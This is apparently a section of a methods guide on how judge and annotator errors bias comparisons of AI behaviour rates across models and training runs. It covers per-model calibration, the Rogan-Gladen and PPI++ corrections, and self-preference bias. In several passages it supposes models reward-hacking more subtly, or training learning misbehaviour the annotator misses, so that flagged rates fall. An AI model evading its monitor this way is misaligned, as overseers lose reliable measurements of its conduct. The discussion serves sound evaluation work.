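Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control wrong passes in finite samples, but their theorem allows 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the calibration sample grows. Part of the remainder depends on one divided by the square root of the number of true cases. This is 0.32 for ten true cases, so the theorem offers little assurance for rare behaviour. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact binomial limits instead. They also advise choosing the judge on separate data.

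## Comparing models when the annotator errs differently on each

A correction that gives the right rate for one model can give the wrong rate for another. Suppose models A and C both show the behaviour in 2% of their transcripts. The annotator's sensitivity is 0.85 on both, but its specificity is 0.97 on A and 0.96 on C, so it flags 4.64% of A's transcripts and 5.62% of C's. With 10,000 transcripts from each model, this gap is about three times its standard error. The difference would therefore be statistically significant even though both models show the behaviour equally often, and more transcripts would make the false result look more certain.

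Correcting both models' rates with the error rates measured on model A widens the false gap from 0.98 to 1.2 percentage points, because the correction divides the gap by J. A's rate becomes 2%, which is right, but C's becomes (0.0562 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.82, or 3.2%.

For two models with the same true rate π, the expected gap between the reported rates is

gap = π × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (difference in specificity)

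where each difference is the value for C minus the value for A. As with a single rate, specificity matters most when the behaviour is rare, and sensitivity when it is common.

### Why error rates differ between models

An annotator can react to how a response is written as well as to what it contains. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

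Some automatic safety judges were much less consistent. The judge built for the HarmBench benchmark missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. The share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 14%. It would therefore label 55% of the original responses harmful but only 39% of the story-like versions, although the true share was 50% in both cases. For another judge, LLaMA Guard, the share labelled harmful rose from 54% to 58%. The sizes of these changes are rough because there were only 50 harmful responses.

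*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the term "model shift" for applying a judge to models other than the one it was validated on. The paper warns that a model can look safe because its style leads the judge to miss harmful responses. Its human labels can't show how often this happens, because people reviewed only responses that an automatic judge had flagged. They confirmed 1,437 of the 6,642 reviewed responses as harmful, or 22%. The paper corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false positives, but the rate would still be too low for a model whose harmful responses the judge misses.

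Models also differ in how they refuse. In the study of refusals described earlier, Kireyev compared two annotators' labels for 15 models. The share of the first annotator's refusals that the second classed as answers ranged from 4.3% for Koala-13b to 82.0% for GPT-4o-mini in ordinary conversations. Kireyev links the 82.0% figure to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to refuse softly, for example by declining part of a request and helping with the rest. The same model's share was 17.3% on riskier prompts, so disagreement depends on the mix of requests as well as the model. These figures measure only disagreement, and either annotator could be wrong.

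For the reasons given earlier, long transcripts can make a model look worse if the annotator labels every step and better if the annotator reads only the beginning.

Sensitivity can also depend on how openly a model reasons. Suppose the annotator's sensitivity is 0.85 on a model that usually mentions its reward hacks in its reasoning and 0.55 on one that rarely does. If both models hacked 20% of their tasks, the annotator would report rates of 19.4% and 13.4%, so the less open model would appear to hack much less often.

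### Judges and related models

Language models may also favour responses from models in their own family, but this is hard to measure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose between responses from each pair of families. They used 194 prompts and showed every pair of responses in both orders.

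Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families confounds bias with response quality. By this measure, Qwen appeared strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi appeared unbiased. The difference mostly reflected quality, because Qwen's responses were the best of the four families and Yi's were the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias was therefore about 7.6 points for both. Across the four families, it averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

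Familiarity may explain part of this. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. The judges also reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two responses swapped places. The judges are older models, and choosing the better of two responses is a different task from labelling a behaviour.

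Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a task closer to behaviour labelling in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response met a criterion that a program could check. The researchers measured how often a judge said a response had met a criterion when the response had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means the judge made this error at the same rate on both.

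| Judge | Following instructions (IFEval) | Passing code tests (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |

GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly overall, and this accuracy figure did not reveal that it overlooked failures in its own programs 20 times as often as in others'. Favouritism may not be the only reason, because a strong model's failures are probably harder to spot than a weak model's, although Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after controlling for difficulty. On instruction-following, only two of twelve judges overlooked their own failures significantly more often than others'. On a set of medical conversations, where a majority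 vote of five models served as the reference, some judges rated themselves more harshly than they rated others.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges reporting lower failure rates for models from their own families. But the comparison it describes is between a judge's own family and other families, and Awuni and colleagues show that this confuses leniency with differences in model quality. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this problem and also found little sign of leniency, so an evaluator should measure the effect for the specific judge and models being used. Choosing a judge unrelated to any of the models removes one possible cause of unequal errors but leaves the others.

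### What a shared correction does to a comparison

Labelling a calibration sample for every model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the annotator's error rates once and reuse them. As noted earlier, the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this only if those rates are the same on every model. Chen and colleagues list error rates that vary with the case as a problem for future work. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler works out what happens when the rates differ between models. The corrected rate for the model without its own calibration sample is then wrong by

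bias = [π × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (difference in specificity)] / J

π is that model's true rate, each difference is that model's value minus the calibrated model's, and J is the calibrated model's. For models A and C, the bias is 0.0098 / 0.82, or 1.2 percentage points. With the same one-point difference in specificity, the bias would be 2 points if J were 0.5 and 9.8 points if J were 0.1.

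Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the division by J. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses one model's calibration sample to correct another, and the annotator has the same error rates on both, only λ = 1/J removes the bias. With that λ, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were equal. In one set of simulations, J was always 0.05 higher on the second model. The shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely even when J was moderate, and the bias grew as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 on the first model and up to 0.3 higher on the second. When J differed most, the shared correction's estimate was further from the true gap than the uncorrected estimate was. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model performed well in both sets. These conditions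 were mild because equal changes in sensitivity and specificity partly cancel in the formula.

#### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

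In biology, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3 but 0.38 on Qwen 2.5, a difference of −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13). The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. "One set" of labels covers the calibration questions for one model, or half of them for both models.

| Method | Labels | Math, Mistral Large | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B |
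|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | – | 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| No correction | None | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | One set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | Two sets | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Separate PPI++ | One set | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
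| Separate PPI++ | Two sets | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind, and still 19 points behind at the upper end of the interval. The uncorrected gap also had the wrong sign, but the correction more than doubled the error.

Fiedler's detailed results show that most of the difference in J comes from sensitivity, although Fiedler emphasises the judges' low specificity on Gemma 3. Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was poor on both, at 0.40 and 0.35. Putting these values into the formula gives a bias of about −46 points for Gemma 3. With the shared correction, Gemma 3's estimated accuracy was 24.4%, while its true accuracy was 76.6%.

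Model family doesn't explain this failure. Mistral Large belongs to neither model's family. Gemma 4 31B is in the same family as Gemma 3, yet it also marked fewer of Gemma 3's correct answers as correct and underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy.

In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but overestimated its size, and with Mistral Large both of its intervals missed the true value. Fiedler treats this as evidence that estimates are fragile when J is low. An unlucky split of the questions seems a likely explanation, since all the results come from one split and PPI++ is nearly unbiased on a random sample at any J. With a J of 0.09, λ would be only about 0.05, so the estimate for Gemma 3 depended almost entirely on the human labels.

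#### When the difference in J gives no warning

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J with an interval, and treating a shared correction as indefensible if the interval excludes zero. A shared correction can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In math with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5 with high confidence when they were almost tied.

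Differences in sensitivity and specificity can also partly cancel out in J when they run in opposite directions. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction gave a gap of 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9) when the true gap was 1.2.

This matters even more for rare behaviour. If the annotator had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.96 on model C, its J would be 0.82, the same as on model A, but the shared correction would still put C's rate at 3.2%. The evaluator should therefore report the differences in sensitivity, specificity and J separately.

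An inaccurate judge can also give a correct gap between two models. In law, Mistral Large's uncorrected labels gave a gap of 2.5 points, very close to the true 2.6, but only because two large errors happened to cancel. The labels put both models' accuracy at about 70%, when it was really 33% and 31%.

### Auditing and correcting each model separately

The safer procedure is to treat each model as a new population:

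1. Run the models on the same tasks where possible, and keep the annotator fixed.
2. Draw a random calibration sample from each model's transcripts, or stratify by the annotator's label. Hide the model's name from the reviewers and mix the samples together.
3. For each model, report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals and sample sizes. Report the differences between models in the same way.
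4. Correct each model's rate with its own sample, using PPI++ for a random sample or the weighted calculation from the previous section for a stratified one.
5. Calculate an interval for the gap by resampling whole tasks, as described below.
6. If the interval includes zero, publish both rates but don't rank the models.

Resampling whole tasks matters because two models often succeed or fail on the same ones. Fiedler uses the same kind of bootstrap described earlier for conversations, but resamples questions, keeping both models' results for each question together and drawing the calibration and test questions separately. If the two models' flags had a correlation of 0.5, treating them as independent would make the interval for the uncorrected gap about 40% too wide.

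With true rates of 2% and 4%, equal error rates and 500 random labels from each model, the interval for the gap would be about ±1.7 percentage points. It would exclude zero in roughly two audits out of three. In the others, the evaluator could not conclude which model misbehaves more, even though one does so twice as often.

The report should also state whether the models shared a calibration sample and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. If J is close to zero for any model, it is better to narrow the claim than to search for the method that gives the most favourable result.

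### What the extra labels buy

The table compares the options for models A and C, whose true rates are equal. The half-widths hold for 10,000 independent transcripts from each model.

| Method | Human labels | Average estimated gap | 95% half-width | Must be equal across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1.0 points | 0.6 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Shared correction, measured on A | 500 | 1.2 points | 0.8 | Sensitivity and specificity |
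| Separate PPI++, random samples | 1,000 | 0 | 1.5 | Nothing |
| Separate stratified samples (100 flagged, 400 unflagged each) | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | Nothing |
| People check every flag | 1,026 | 0 | 0.4 | Sensitivity |

The shared correction halves the labelling and gives a narrower interval than either separate correction, but that interval would usually exclude the true gap of zero. In Fiedler's experiment, PPI++ with one set of labels did far better than the shared correction without using more human labels.

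Proving that a shared correction is safe can take more work than avoiding it. The bias would stay below about half a point only if the annotator's specificity on the two models differed by less than 0.4 points. Measuring the difference that precisely would take about 14,000 random labels from each model, which is more than the number of transcripts in the example. Checking every flag takes far less work when the behaviour is rare.

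Sharing a correction across models is easier to defend when the behaviour is common, J is high, and earlier audits of similar models found nearly equal error rates. Fiedler suggests reusing a calibration sample only after such a check. With twenty models, an evaluator might use a shared correction for an initial comparison, then separately audit the few models whose ranking affects a decision.

### Before and after training

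Comparing one model before and after training raises the same problem, because training can change how visible a behaviour is. Suppose the true rate stays at 4%, but the model learns to hack more subtly and the annotator's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The reported rate would fall from 6.28% to 5.28%. If people checked every flag, the confirmed rate would fall from 3.4% to 2.4%, an apparent reduction of 29% even though the model misbehaves as often as before.

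Annotator errors can also hide a real improvement. If training halved the true rate to 2% but the annotator's specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.95, the reported rate would rise from 6.28% to 6.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns more generally that some reported progress may come from errors in judging rather than better models.

Training could accidentally make a model's misbehaviour harder for the annotator to detect. The experiment by Eiras and colleagues suggests that training a model to write in a more narrative style could make some judges miss more harmful responses. The risk is greater if developers penalise the model whenever the annotator flags it, because the model can then avoid the penalty either by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways that the annotator misses. The share of responses flagged falls in both cases.

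Testing this directly would require human labels from several stages of training. Kireyev's data on three dated versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo offer a weaker check. Of the responses that the first annotator labelled as refusals, the second labelled 11.7% as answers for the March 2023 version, 6.4% for November 2023 and 4.5% for January 2024. Both annotators still found that the refusal rate on risky prompts rose and then fell, with the first reporting about 4%, 16% and 9% and the second about 4%, 17% and 11%. Large changes can therefore remain detectable despite a moderate shift in labelling, at least when the two annotators don't miss the same things. The versions also served different users at different times, so training alone may not explain the changes in refusals.

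The old calibration labels came from the old model's transcripts, so the evaluator needs a new sample after training. Reviewers should label transcripts from both versions together, without knowing which is which, because their own standards may have drifted since the first audit. If the annotator's labels influenced training, the evaluator should also search the new model's unflagged transcripts with a method that training did not use. A lower flagged share is convincing only if that search finds no more missed cases than it did in the old model's transcripts.
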